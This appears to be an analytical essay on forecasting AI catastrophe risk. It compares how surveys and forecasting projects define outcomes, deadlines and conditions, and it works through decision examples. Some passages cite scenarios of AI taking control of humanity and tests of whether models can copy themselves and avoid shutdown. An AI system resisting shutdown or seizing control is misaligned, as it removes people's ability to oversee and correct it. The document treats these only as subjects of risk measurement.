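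The groups nearly agreed on the total over 1,000 years, but they expected different outcomes within the set. For extinction that AI causes deliberately by 2100, the concerned group's median was 12% and the skeptics' was 0.02%. For a large fall in well-being because people misuse AI, the skeptics gave 4% and the concerned group 2%. The skeptics' total rose so much partly because the broader set included a harm they found more plausible than the concerned group did.

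The 2022 tournament had shown a similar effect when outcomes were defined by deaths alone. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that by 2100 AI would cause a catastrophe, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity, and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. In both groups, the estimate for catastrophe was four to six times as high as the estimate for extinction.

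### Rigor and relevance

Before the adversarial collaboration began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had described this difficulty in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* as a trade-off between rigor and relevance. A question is rigorous if judges can resolve it objectively, and relevant if its answer matters to a decision. But "rigorous resolution of the most policy-relevant questions may take decades", by which time it may be too late to act. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making* lists relevance, along with cost, as an obstacle to using forecasting methods in practice, because decision-makers can't always tell how a rigorous question connects to the choice they face.

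Karger and colleagues propose asking a portfolio of questions, some easy to resolve but of doubtful relevance and others clearly relevant but hard to resolve. For the first kind, forecasters would look for early warning signs that people can check within a few years.

In the adversarial collaboration, for example, FRI asked whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the wild. Judges can answer this question by reading what the testers publish, and the question seems closely related to loss of control. But participants disagreed about what a "yes" would mean. A skeptic with the alias James said that models might only barely have the three abilities, and that the discovery would probably lead people to strengthen safeguards. Some concerned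 participants said they would be less worried after a "yes", because it would show that testers could catch such behavior in time. Others would be more worried, because dangerous AI would be arriving sooner than they had expected.

For questions that nobody can resolve soon, Karger and colleagues suggest reciprocal scoring. Organizers randomly divide accurate forecasters into separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. The organizers can score these predictions within days, even if the event is decades away. This is supposed to encourage honest forecasts because each team expects the other to look for the true answer, so its best guess at the truth is also its best guess at the other team's forecast.

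Organizers could use reciprocal scoring to evaluate forecasts on a question such as "Will humanity lose control of its future by 2100?" without waiting until 2100. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between teams may only reflect shared misconceptions. If the question is vague, a team could also score well by guessing how the other team will interpret "lose control", without learning anything about how likely it is. Organizers would therefore still need to define the term.

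Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written one of the most detailed arguments that AI could disempower humanity, warned that overly precise premises exclude relevant scenarios. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) divides the argument into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. Multiplying the six gives about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070.

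Over-precision does more damage in an argument of this form than in a single question. If the wording of each of the six premises leaves out a tenth of the cases that matter, the final product covers only about 53% of them (0.9<sup>6</sup>), even though no single premise looks badly worded. If Greenblatt is right, FRI's definition has a similar defect, even though each of its thresholds sounds like a reasonable description of a ruined civilization.

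Leaving everything vague would bring back the confusion between Alice and Bob. The warning instead suggests that researchers should test a draft definition as Greenblatt did, by writing down several futures they would call catastrophic and checking whether each one counts. This test might have revealed the gap in FRI's definition before the forecasting started.

### Why one severity scale can't hold both

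Disasters can be ranked by death toll, since one that kills two billion people is worse than one that kills a million if nothing else differs. Disempowerment has no obvious place in that ranking.

Suppose an AI-designed virus kills two billion people, and the survivors rebuild and go on governing themselves. In a second case, AI systems take permanent control of the world and nobody dies. People who care most about those now alive will think the virus far worse, but people who care most about what humanity could become over millions of years may think the takeover worse, because the survivors of the virus still have that future. More data wouldn't settle the disagreement, because both sides already know what happens in each case.

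Anyone who puts deaths and lost control on a single scale still has to decide how they compare. Saeri and colleagues put authoritarian lock-in on the same level as a million deaths, though they suspected that 100 million would be closer. Either figure is a moral judgment about how many deaths are as bad as a loss of freedom. Experts who reject that judgment still have to use it when they assign their points, and readers can't tell which of them did so reluctantly.

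The probability of extinction sets a minimum for that of existential catastrophe, but the probabilities of mass death and disempowerment don't limit each other this way. A tenth of humanity could die without anyone losing control to AI, and AI could take control without killing anyone. If a forecaster gives 5% to the first event and 30% to the second, the chance of at least one is between 30% (if the deaths would occur only in a takeover) and 35% (if the two would never occur together). Researchers who want that total also have to ask how likely the two are to happen together.

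### How surveys word disempowerment

FRI asked its participants about loss of control in a separate question. They gave the year, if any, by which they expected to agree that AI had "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future". FRI explained that this meant AI having at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median year was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics, and three of the 11 skeptics answered "never".

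The comparison with other species is vivid and doesn't require measuring power in dollars or weapons, but it leaves open what kind of power counts. For example, humans have never managed to get rid of rats, though they can destroy gorillas' habitat fairly easily.

The answers also show how much FRI's main definition left out. FRI took "never" to mean that a participant thought displacement less than 50% likely, so participants who named a year presumably thought it at least 50% likely by then. On that reading, the typical concerned participant gave displacement by 2045 at least a 50% chance, but existential catastrophe by 2100 only a 20% chance. That leaves at least 30 percentage points for futures where AI becomes the dominant force without extinction or permanent collapse by 2100.

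Some of those futures may be takeovers like Greenblatt's, but others may be ones that people would accept or even welcome, since some participants said they didn't necessarily see displacement as bad. The answers don't separate the probabilities of the two. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged when it announced the results that its definition of "AI takeover" may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad.

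A much larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), specified how bad the outcome had to be. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. This wording excludes a handover of power that people would welcome, but because of the word "similarly", each respondent has to decide what kind of disempowerment is as bad as extinction. Greenblatt's peaceful scenario will count for someone who cares most about humanity's long-run potential, but not for someone who thinks that only a miserable captivity is as bad as extinction.

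Another group of respondents got a narrower version, which counted only outcomes caused by human inability to control advanced AI systems. Their median was 10%, compared with 5% for the broader version. An event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the gap must come from the wording or from differences between the respondents. The narrower version describes a specific way for things to go wrong, which may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

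Carlsmith avoids part of this problem by separating what happens from whether it is bad. He gives a 40% chance, if his earlier premises hold, that misaligned AI systems permanently disempower nearly all of humanity. He then gives a 95% chance that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Someone who thinks humanity could flourish under AI rule can accept the first number and reject the second. Survey designers could likewise ask how likely AI is to take control, and then how likely that is to be a catastrophe if it happens. Legislators and companies define loss of control to decide when legal duties or safeguards apply, so they need wording that fits much smaller events.

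## Choosing the time horizon and the assumed conditions

Forecasters who agree on what counts as a catastrophe still have to choose a deadline and decide what to assume about the years before it. If they choose differently, readers usually can't convert one forecast to the deadline and assumptions of another, because the conversion depends on beliefs that the forecaster hasn't stated.

### From one date to another

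A probability "by 2100" combines the risks of many separate years. The yearly hazard is the probability that an event happens in a particular year if it hasn't happened already. If the hazards in successive years are h<sub>1</sub>, h<sub>2</sub> and so on, the probability that the event happens within n years is:

P(n) = 1 − (1 − h<sub>1</sub>)(1 − h<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − h<sub>n</sub>)

If the annual hazard h is constant, the probability of a catastrophe within n years is 1 − (1 − h)<sup>n</sup>, so the probability for one time horizon is enough to calculate it for any other. If the hazard varies from year to year, many different patterns give the same cumulative probability.

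Suppose Carol and Dan both give a 5% chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by the end of 2100. Carol thinks that companies will soon build AI powerful enough to do this, and that after a dangerous decade people will have learned to control it. Dan thinks that present methods will stall and that most of the danger will come later.

| | Carol | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly hazard, 2027 to 2035 | 0.5% | 0.01% |
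| Yearly hazard, 2036 to 2100 | 0.0095% | 0.0775% |
| Probability by the end of 2035 | 4.4% | 0.09% |
| Probability by the end of 2100 | 5% | 5% |
| Probability from 2036 to 2100 if nothing has happened by then | 0.6% | 4.9% |

Researchers who asked only about 2100 would conclude that Carol and Dan agree, but the pair's forecasts for 2035 differ by a factor of nearly 50. If no catastrophe has happened by 2036, Carol will be much less worried than Dan, though neither will have changed their mind. Someone tracking Carol's p(doom) would see it fall by almost 90% and might look for good news to explain the drop.

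Real forecasts for several dates show how much the pattern can vary. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives figures from LEAP's experts, collected in May and June 2026, and from AIRO's AI models, collected in September on a similar question. Both concern AI causing the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity. The hazards in the table are calculated from those figures, assuming the risk is spread evenly within each period.

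| | LEAP experts | AIRO |
|---|---|---|
| Probability by 2030 | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| Probability by 2050 | 2% | 6% |
| Probability by 2100 | 5% | 12.3% |
| Yearly hazard until the end of 2030 | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| Yearly hazard, 2031 to 2050 | 0.09% | 0.29% |
| Yearly hazard, 2051 to 2100 | 0.06% | 0.14% |

(AIRO updates its forecasts regularly, so other accounts give slightly different figures, such as under 5% by 2050.)

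The experts' hazard is almost constant. A steady risk that reached 5% by 2100 would be 0.3% by 2030 and 1.7% by 2050, very close to their answers. But the median for each date may come from a different expert, so individual experts may not expect a steady risk. AIRO's hazard more than doubles after 2030 and then halves. It also varies before 2030, since the AI models' estimate for the next 12 months is only 0.01%, about a tenth of the yearly average until 2030. The models' estimates are 1.6 times the experts' for 2030, 3 times for 2050 and 2.5 times for 2100, so the size of the gap depends on the date chosen.

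The direction of a trend can also depend on the date. The experts in FRI's 2022 tournament gave the same event a probability of 0.35% by 2030 and 12% by 2100. Their 2030 forecast works out to about 0.04% a year. By 2026, the forecast yearly risk until 2030 had risen by nearly 60%, while the forecast for 2100 had fallen by more than half. The two panels consisted of different people, which could explain either change. Still, people could choose whichever date supported their claim that experts were becoming more or less worried.

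To convert a forecast from one date to another, readers need to know when the forecaster expects the danger and why. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) provides part of this information for the LEAP panel. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the experts put the chance of this happening by 2039 at 25%, by 2050 at 50% and by 2065 at 75%. Multiplying these figures by 80% gives overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60%.

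Two experts might both accept those dates, spread the probability evenly between those dates, think that only AGI could kill a tenth of humanity, and put the risk by 2100 at 5%. If one thinks all the danger comes in the year AGI arrives, that expert should put the risk at about 0.4% by 2030 and 2.5% by 2050. If the other thinks every year with AGI is equally dangerous, the figures should be about 0.02% and 0.6%. LEAP's answers of 0.3% and 2% are much closer to the first expert's, though they would also fit a view in which weaker AI systems are already dangerous. Experts who agree about both AGI and the total risk can therefore still differ twentyfold on the risk by 2030.

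Asking for several dates, as LEAP and AIRO do, solves this problem and takes respondents little extra time. A standard that fixed only one date would hide the difference between Carol and Dan. Vague dates don't help. When FRI announced AIRO, it compared LEAP's figures with Amodei's 25%, which it dated only to "the next few decades", and that could mean 2050 or 2070.

### Assuming slow or rapid progress

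Conditional forecasts and unconditional ones are connected by the law of total probability. A forecaster divides the future into scenarios that don't overlap and that leave nothing out, estimates the probability of a catastrophe in each, and weights each estimate by the probability of its scenario:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | slow) × P(slow) + P(catastrophe | rapid) × P(rapid) + …

The vertical bar means "given". LEAP's ninth wave used this kind of scenario. With slow progress, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The median experts' answers were:

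| AI kills a tenth of humanity by | Slow progress | No assumption | Rapid progress | Rapid divided by slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 5 |

The Forecasting Research Institute summarizes rapid progress as increasing risk roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. One likely reason is that the scenarios only describe progress up to 2030. If progress is slow until then, there is little time to develop a dangerous AI by 2030, but there are another 20 years to catch up by 2050.

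Oddly, the ratio then stops falling. These figures imply that even between 2051 and 2100, the yearly hazard is about five times as high after rapid progress as after slow progress. The experts may think that AI that is still weak in 2030 will stay weak for a long time. Or they may have judged the rapid scenario to be about five times as dangerous and applied that multiple to both later dates. Either way, a claim such as "five times the risk" needs a date, just as a probability does.

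Readers can't reliably work out from the published medians how likely the experts think each scenario is. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, rapid progress would need a probability of 24% to produce the unconditional 0.3% for 2030, because 0.24 × 1% + 0.76 × 0.08% is about 0.3%. The same calculation gives 25% from the 2050 figures and 37.5% from the 2100 figures, but the chance of rapid progress by 2030 can't depend on which later date the forecaster is considering. The mismatch doesn't prove that any expert was inconsistent, since LEAP also has a moderate scenario that this calculation leaves out, and a group's medians needn't obey the law of total probability even if every member's forecasts do. Researchers who publish conditional forecasts should also publish the probabilities of the conditions.

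The assumed pace of progress affects some outcomes much more than others. The experts expected the losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI, nearly $21 billion in 2025, to reach $46 billion in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The rapid figure is about half again as high as the slow one, whereas the risk of catastrophe by 2030 is twelve times as high. The assumption also affects how AI compares with other dangers. The median expert attributed about 30% of all global catastrophic risk to AI if progress is slow and 67% if it is rapid. A government deciding how to divide its attention between AI and natural pandemics, for example, would get a different answer from each scenario.

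AIRO uses a condition that is easier to check. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many tests into one score, and AIRO's AI forecasters predicted that the best score on 10 March 2027 would be 176. Each forecaster then had to assume that the best score would equal its own 75th-percentile forecast, which it gave a 25% chance of being beaten. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, under this assumption, the forecast probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to roughly 0.67%.

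That is much smaller than LEAP's 12.5, but the two numbers measure different things. AIRO compares a high score with no assumption, while LEAP compares two opposite scenarios. The equivalent figure for LEAP, rapid progress compared with no assumption, is 3.3. AIRO's condition is also much milder, since we would learn less about the world from a one-in-four surprise six months from now than from AI that outperforms the best humans at almost everything. Each model also used its own 75th percentile, so the four may have assumed different scores. A shared condition would have to use the same score for all of them.

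### Learning something and doing something

Policymakers want to know what would happen if they acted. A conditional probability is what they should expect if they learned that some condition was true. Learning that a condition is true can raise the estimated risk of catastrophe even when bringing that condition about would lower the risk.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI companies will develop dangerous models. The government will restrict the release of models with a probability of 80% if they are dangerous and 10% if they aren't. A restriction halves the risk of a catastrophe, from 10% to 5% if the models are dangerous and from 0.1% to 0.05% if they aren't.

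| | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| A forecaster learns that the government has restricted releases | 3.4% |
| A forecaster learns that it has not | 0.6% |
| The government decides to restrict releases whatever the models are like | 1.04% |
| The government decides never to restrict releases | 2.08% |

The last two rows show that restrictions halve the risk, which is what a policymaker needs to know. In the first two rows, a catastrophe is more than five times as likely when the government has imposed restrictions, but only because governments in this example mostly impose them when the models are dangerous. A minister who read only the conditional forecasts would make the wrong decision, even if every forecaster were perfectly accurate.

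The forecasting platform Metaculus says that comparing conditional forecasts gives information about the impact of decisions, but concedes that completely disentangling the causes is difficult. One of its examples is a forecast of COVID deaths in 2021, depending on which party controlled the US presidency and Congress. A worsening epidemic in 2020 could have changed both the election result and the number of deaths the following year, so the difference between the two forecasts would not have measured the effect of either party's policies.

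LEAP's scenarios have the same limitation. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel wrote that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. This causal argument gives some support to people who want to slow AI down. But the LEAP figures average over all the reasons why progress might be slow, so it doesn't follow that a treaty to slow AI would cut the risk by a factor of 12.5. Under a treaty, present methods would still work and somebody might cheat by using them to build a dangerous system, which nobody could do if progress were slow because those methods had stopped working. A treaty could also do more good than a technical obstacle would, if it came with safety rules.

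In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for arguing that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, lists his objections to p(doom). His first is that "you want action-conditional doom", meaning the probability of doom given what people do about it. He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. Commenters pointed out that this question also needs definitions. One asked whose policy he meant, since a UN treaty, American regulation and an agreement among the leading laboratories are very different. Another asked how low the probability of extinction must be for a policy to count as preventing it, because no policy would bring it to zero.

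Another commenter preferred asking for the probability of a bad outcome given both the facts about misalignment and the strategy people use against it. This separates what people learn from what they do. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried something similar for biological weapons. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They also estimated how the risk would change if language models reached certain levels of ability, and if various safeguards were in place.

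If forecasters compare the risk with and without safeguards at the same level of model capability, they don't have to treat the safeguards as a sign of how capable the models are. This removes the main source of confusion in the example of the government restrictions. Some confusion may remain, because a government might adopt safeguards after an attack, and the attack would itself be evidence of danger. Question writers can address this by telling forecasters to assume that the safeguards take effect for a reason unrelated to any new evidence of danger. This assumption is artificial, but it lets forecasters evaluate the choice the policymaker faces.

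### Superintelligence with present techniques

The post about Yudkowsky proposes something more modest, that people at least distinguish the probability of doom "if we build superintelligence soon under present conditions using present techniques" from their overall probability. An overall number mixes together two different questions, how hard it is to survive superintelligence and how competently humanity will go about it.

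A commenter replied that developers won't use present techniques to build superintelligence, and that much of the question is whether the techniques they do use will be good enough. An estimate that assumes present techniques could therefore drastically overestimate the risk. The commenter also expected repeated frustration when one person quoted that estimate and another mistook it for a forecast of what will happen on the current path.

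Reading a conditional probability as an overall forecast would mislead more for some people's answers than for others'. Suppose Erin thinks there is a 60% chance of doom if companies build superintelligence soon with present techniques, but only a 10% chance that they will. She gives a 70% chance that they will build it later with better techniques, at an 8% risk of doom, and a 20% chance that they won't build it at all. Her overall probability of doom is 0.10 × 60% + 0.70 × 8%, or 11.6%, so 60% overstates it by a factor of about five. Frank also gives 60% for the first scenario, but he thinks it is 90% likely to happen. His overall probability is therefore at least 54%, which is close to 60%.

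The commenter's worry seems realistic, given that journalists attached a new deadline and a new condition to Hubinger's single sentence within days. But the proposal was to give both numbers, and a reader who sees both is less likely to confuse them. A bigger problem for standardizing the question is that "soon" and "present techniques" mean something different every year. If the answer rose from 40% in one survey to 60% in the next, respondents might have become more pessimistic about the same techniques or been judging different ones. The question would need to name a date and describe the techniques.

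### Choosing which conditions to ask about

Researchers could attach hundreds of conditions to a forecast, far more than respondents have time to consider. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how FRI tried to find the most informative ones. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the team interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first estimated the probability that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100. They then suggested events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by various earlier dates and that would greatly change their estimate. FRI offered $1,000 for suggestions that led to the best questions.

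The team turned the suggestions into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters who were skeptical about AI risk spent about a minute on each, and five people who knew the views of concerned experts ranked the questions on those experts' behalf. Based mostly on these ratings, the team chose 13 questions for a longer survey and asked the superforecasters to spend about 20 minutes on each.

To compare questions, the researchers calculated the value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects to learn from an answer. Call the extinction question U and the possible earlier event c. The formula is:

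VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another. For a forecast that moves from p to q, it is:

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

D is zero if the forecast doesn't move. The formula gives a low value to events that wouldn't change the forecast and to most events that almost certainly won't happen. A question has the highest possible value if its answer would reveal whether extinction will occur. That value is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), where p is now the forecaster's current probability of extinction. McCaslin and colleagues report each question's value as a percentage of this maximum.

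For example, one superforecaster gave a 0.5% probability that by 2030, AI systems in some country would be stopping large numbers of people from voting, moving freely or using their money, among other restrictions. The superforecaster put the probability of extinction at 0.1%, or 10% if this happened.

1. If the event doesn't happen, the extinction forecast falls to (0.001 − 0.005 × 0.10) / 0.995, or about 0.05%.
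2. If it does happen, the forecast moves from 0.1% to 10%, for which D is 0.3666. Multiplied by the event's probability of 0.005, this contributes 0.00183.
3. The fall from 0.1% to 0.05% has a D of only 0.00015. Multiplied by 0.995, it contributes another 0.00015.
4. The total is 0.00198. The maximum for a forecaster at 0.1% is 0.00791, so the question reaches 25% of the maximum.

This question ranked first among those about 2030 for the superforecasters, with a mean of 3.55%, but nearly all of that comes from this one person. The other seven average about 0.5%, below the all-eight average of 1.37% on a question about whether experts would consider extinction-level pathogens feasible. McCaslin and colleagues kept the extreme answer because, in such a small group, it might represent a real body of opinion. The question also ranked first among those about 2030 for the concerned experts, though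 only five of them answered it.

The method found better conditions than choosing by popularity would have. Its questions about 2030 were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the most popular AI questions about that period on two forecasting platforms. One of those popular questions, a well-known bet on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, scored only 0.27%. The filtering worked less well for the experts. As a check, the team had included a randomly chosen question from the bottom half of the rankings, about AI systems buying goods and services on their own. The experts rated it the second most informative question about 2030.

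The superforecasters' best question was whether AI would kill more than a million people by 2050 without anyone intending it, and whether experts would then judge that the world's response had not noticeably reduced the risk of similar events. Even this question scored only 6.34% of the maximum, so assuming a few well-chosen conditions would still leave most of the uncertainty about extinction. The researchers also didn't require the events to be causes of extinction, so a high-scoring event is something to watch for but not necessarily something to prevent.

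In a later survey, seven of the superforecasters applied the law of total probability directly. The team listed all 16 combinations of yes and no answers to four of the most informative questions. Each superforecaster estimated the probability of every combination and the chance of extinction in each. The form then showed them the overall probability of extinction that their answers implied. On average, the group's estimated chance of extinction would rise to about 11 times its earlier level if all four events happened and fall to about a third of that level if none did.

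The average overall probability of extinction was 0.94% in this survey, compared with 0.25% in the main one several months earlier. Two superforecasters had raised their estimates about fourfold, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%, while the other five hadn't changed theirs. McCaslin and colleagues can't say whether the two were reacting to events between the surveys or to thinking through the scenarios. If it was the scenarios, the same question about extinction could get different answers depending on whether questions about scenarios came before it. A standard would then have to fix the order of the questions as well as their wording.

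## Why different decisions need different probabilities

The main objection to a single standard is that many readers couldn't use the resulting forecasts to make decisions. If all forecasters agreed on one outcome, one deadline and one set of assumptions, readers could compare every published number. But someone choosing between two actions needs to know how likely each outcome they care about would be under each action, and the probability of one event chosen by somebody else rarely provides that information.

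### When one probability is enough

Decision theorists rank actions by expected value, which is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each outcome is if the decision-maker takes that action. For an action a with possible outcomes o<sub>1</sub>, o<sub>2</sub> and so on:

EV(a) = P(o<sub>1</sub> | do a) × V(o<sub>1</sub>) + P(o<sub>2</sub> | do a) × V(o<sub>2</sub>) + …

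V is how good or bad an outcome is for the decision-maker, including any downsides of the action itself. The formula uses "do a" rather than "a" because learning that somebody took an action can be evidence of danger, as in the example of the government restrictions.

Sometimes a decision needs only one probability. Suppose carrying an umbrella makes a wet day better by 4 units and a dry day worse by 1. Carrying it is worthwhile if 4 × P(rain) is more than 1 × (1 − P(rain)), which is true when the chance of rain is above 20%. Someone in a new suit will have a lower threshold and someone in a raincoat a higher one, but they can all use the same forecast.

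The same reasoning can work for a standard AI event, S, with probability p. Let d<sub>S</sub> be how much better action a is than action b if S happens, and d<sub>N</sub> how much better it is if S doesn't happen. Either number can be negative. Then:

EV(a) − EV(b) = p × d<sub>S</sub> + (1 − p) × d<sub>N</sub>

A decision-maker who knows the two differences needs only p if two conditions hold. First, the difference in value between the actions must not vary among the futures where S happens, or among those where it doesn't. Second, the choice of action must not change the probability of S, or must change it by an amount the decision-maker knows.

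An umbrella is useless in a gale, so to decide whether to carry one you need a forecast of wind as well as rain. Carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather, but people who want to prevent an AI catastrophe act in order to change its probability, and they disagree about how much any given action would change it.

### Two forecasters who both say 10%

In an invented example, the standard event is that AI kills a tenth of humanity by the end of 2100, and Gina and Hugo both give it a 10% probability.

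| | Gina | Hugo |
|---|---|---|
| Standard event by the end of 2100 | 10% | 10% |
| The same event by the end of 2031 | 4% | 0.2% |
| Permanent disempowerment by 2100 without mass deaths | 2% | 30% |
| Standard event by 2100 if a leading company delays its next model by a year | 9.9% | 10.02% |

Gina thinks much of the danger comes from hasty releases in the next few years, and that another year of testing would catch some of the problems. Hugo expects most of the danger to come later. He also thinks that if the company waits, a less careful rival will take the lead.

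The company has to decide whether to release the model now. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so on Gina's forecast a delay prevents about 800,000 deaths in expectation (0.1% of 800 million). On Hugo's forecast it causes about 160,000. The company could reasonably weigh Gina's 800,000 lives against a year's revenue, but if Hugo is right, a delay loses both revenue and lives. The company can't tell from the 10% that the two agree on whether waiting is good or bad.

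A life insurer has a million policies that run until the end of 2031 and pay $100,000 each. If AI killed a tenth of humanity by then, and policyholders died at the same rate as everyone else, the claims would come to $10 billion. The insurer holds enough money to pay its claims in 99 out of 100 possible futures, so it can ignore an event with a probability below 1%. It would have to set aside the full $10 billion if it used Gina's 4%, but could set aside nothing for this event if it used Hugo's 0.2%. Extra reserves help only if the event happens while the policies are running, and the standard question doesn't distinguish a catastrophe in 2030 from one in 2090.

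The standard number would be even less useful to insurers of property and businesses. Their AI claims would mostly come from smaller events, such as a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals and ports. Those events are all included in the 90% probability that the standard event doesn't happen.

A foundation has $100 million to spend on one of two programs. A defense program against AI-designed pathogens and other weapons would remove a hundredth of the risk of the standard event. A program to keep people in control of AI systems would remove a hundredth of the risk of disempowerment without mass deaths. The foundation considers the two outcomes equally bad. On Gina's forecast, the defense program removes 0.1 percentage points of risk and the control program removes 0.02, so the defense program is five times as good. On Hugo's forecast, the figures are 0.1 and 0.3, so the control program is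 three times as good.

That result also depends on the foundation's values. With either forecast, it would choose the defense program if it thought disempowerment was less than a third as bad as the death of a tenth of humanity, and the control program if it thought disempowerment was more than five times as bad. Gina and Hugo's disagreement matters only to funders whose values fall between those limits, which probably includes many of them.

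Arguments about where to put effort also depend on changes in risk. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers explains why he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. Gowers writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, it would surely be worth doing, because the expected number of lives saved is over eight million.

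The figure of eight million is right if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, for example from 10% to 9.9%. The benefit is then the same for someone who puts the risk at 5% and someone who puts it at 50%. If 0.1% meant a thousandth of the existing risk, someone who puts the risk at 10% would expect to save about 820,000 lives, and someone who puts it at 1% only 82,000. So an agreed p(doom) is useful to people who know what share of the risk their work would remove, but not to those who already know the reduction in percentage points. Hardly anyone knows either figure. Gowers made his decision without a settled probability, and says he joined partly because he doesn't know how worried he ought to be and the stakes are so high.

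### Blackwell's result

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved a theorem that generalizes the objection. One source of information is a coarser version of another if you could produce it from the other alone, by merging categories, rounding numbers or adding random noise. Blackwell proved that the coarser source is never more useful to a decision-maker, whatever they are deciding and whatever they value. Anyone with the detailed version can discard the detail and do what they would have done with the coarse one.

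The foundation's choice shows how much the detail can be worth. Suppose the foundation hears only that a well-informed forecaster gives the standard event a 10% probability, and it thinks the forecaster is equally likely to have Gina's views or Hugo's.

1. With only the 10%, the foundation expects the control program to remove 0.16 percentage points of risk, which is the average of 0.02 and 0.3. The defense program would remove 0.1, so it chooses control.
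2. With the full forecast, it chooses defense if the forecaster agrees with Gina (0.1 points) and control if the forecaster agrees with Hugo (0.3 points). On average it removes 0.2 points.
3. The detail is therefore worth 0.04 points. If $100 million buys 0.16 points, 0.04 points are worth $25 million at the same rate.

A foundation that thinks disempowerment is only a tenth as bad as mass death would fund defense either way, so the detail wouldn't help it decide. Having the detail can't make the decision worse, because the foundation can ignore it.

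Blackwell also proved the converse. If one source is not a coarser version of another, it is the better of the two for at least one possible decision. You can't work out Hugo's probability of disempowerment from his probability of mass death, or the other way around, so a standard that kept only the death toll would be worse for some decisions than one that kept only disempowerment, and better for others. More careful wording can't remove that conflict, because it comes from choosing one event and dropping the other.

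But the theorem assumes that getting and using information takes no effort. Somebody has to write the extra questions, forecasters have to answer them, and readers have to absorb the results. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* mentions two attempts by Rob Bensinger to go beyond a single number. In 2021 he sent about 117 people working on long-term AI risk a two-question survey. It asked how likely the future was to be drastically worse because humanity did too little technical safety research, and how likely it was to be drastically worse because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. In 2023 he made a much more detailed chart of people's views. The post calls the chart too complex to be a useful barometer of opinion, except as a one-time effort. One commenter points out that p(doom) is short enough for tweets and shouted conversations at parties.

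Whether the detail is worth the time or money it takes depends on the reader. A foundation with $100 million to spend should be willing to pay anything less than $25 million for a survey to find out whether to believe Gina or Hugo. A newspaper reader with no decision to make may not want to spend even ten minutes on the detail. The theorem also assumes that people interpret what they read correctly. Readers who mistook Erin's 60%, which assumed present techniques, for her overall forecast would have been better off without it.

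### Starting from the decision

Some people in the AI debate advise working backward from the decision, as engineers do in probabilistic risk assessment. You start by finding the thresholds, the probabilities at which your decision would change. Then you collect plausible estimates of p(doom) from experts and models. If the thresholds are 10% and 90%, for example, and all the estimates lie between them, you can stop, because a more precise estimate wouldn't change your decision. If the estimates fall on both sides of a threshold, you ask whether more research would be worth the effort. If it would, you divide the question into parts, give each part to the people who know most about it, and repeat the process.

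To find a threshold, suppose a rule costs c and removes a share r of the risk of an event that would do L worth of damage. The rule is worth adopting if p is above:

p* = c / (r × L)

Suppose a safety rule costs $80 billion and removes 1% of the risk that AI kills a tenth of humanity. If the government values each life at $1 million, 800 million deaths are a loss of $800 trillion. The threshold probability, above which the rule is worth its cost, is $80 billion divided by 1% of $800 trillion, or 1%.

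The superforecasters (2.13%) and experts (12%) in FRI's 2022 tournament and LEAP's experts (5%) all gave forecasts for 2100 above that threshold. The government should therefore adopt the rule whichever forecast is right, even though the highest is almost six times the lowest. If the rule cost $320 billion, the threshold would be 4%, and the government would have to decide whether to believe the superforecasters or the experts. Researchers can compare all three forecasts with one threshold only because all three groups forecast the same event, so this approach benefits from shared wording even though it starts with a particular decision.

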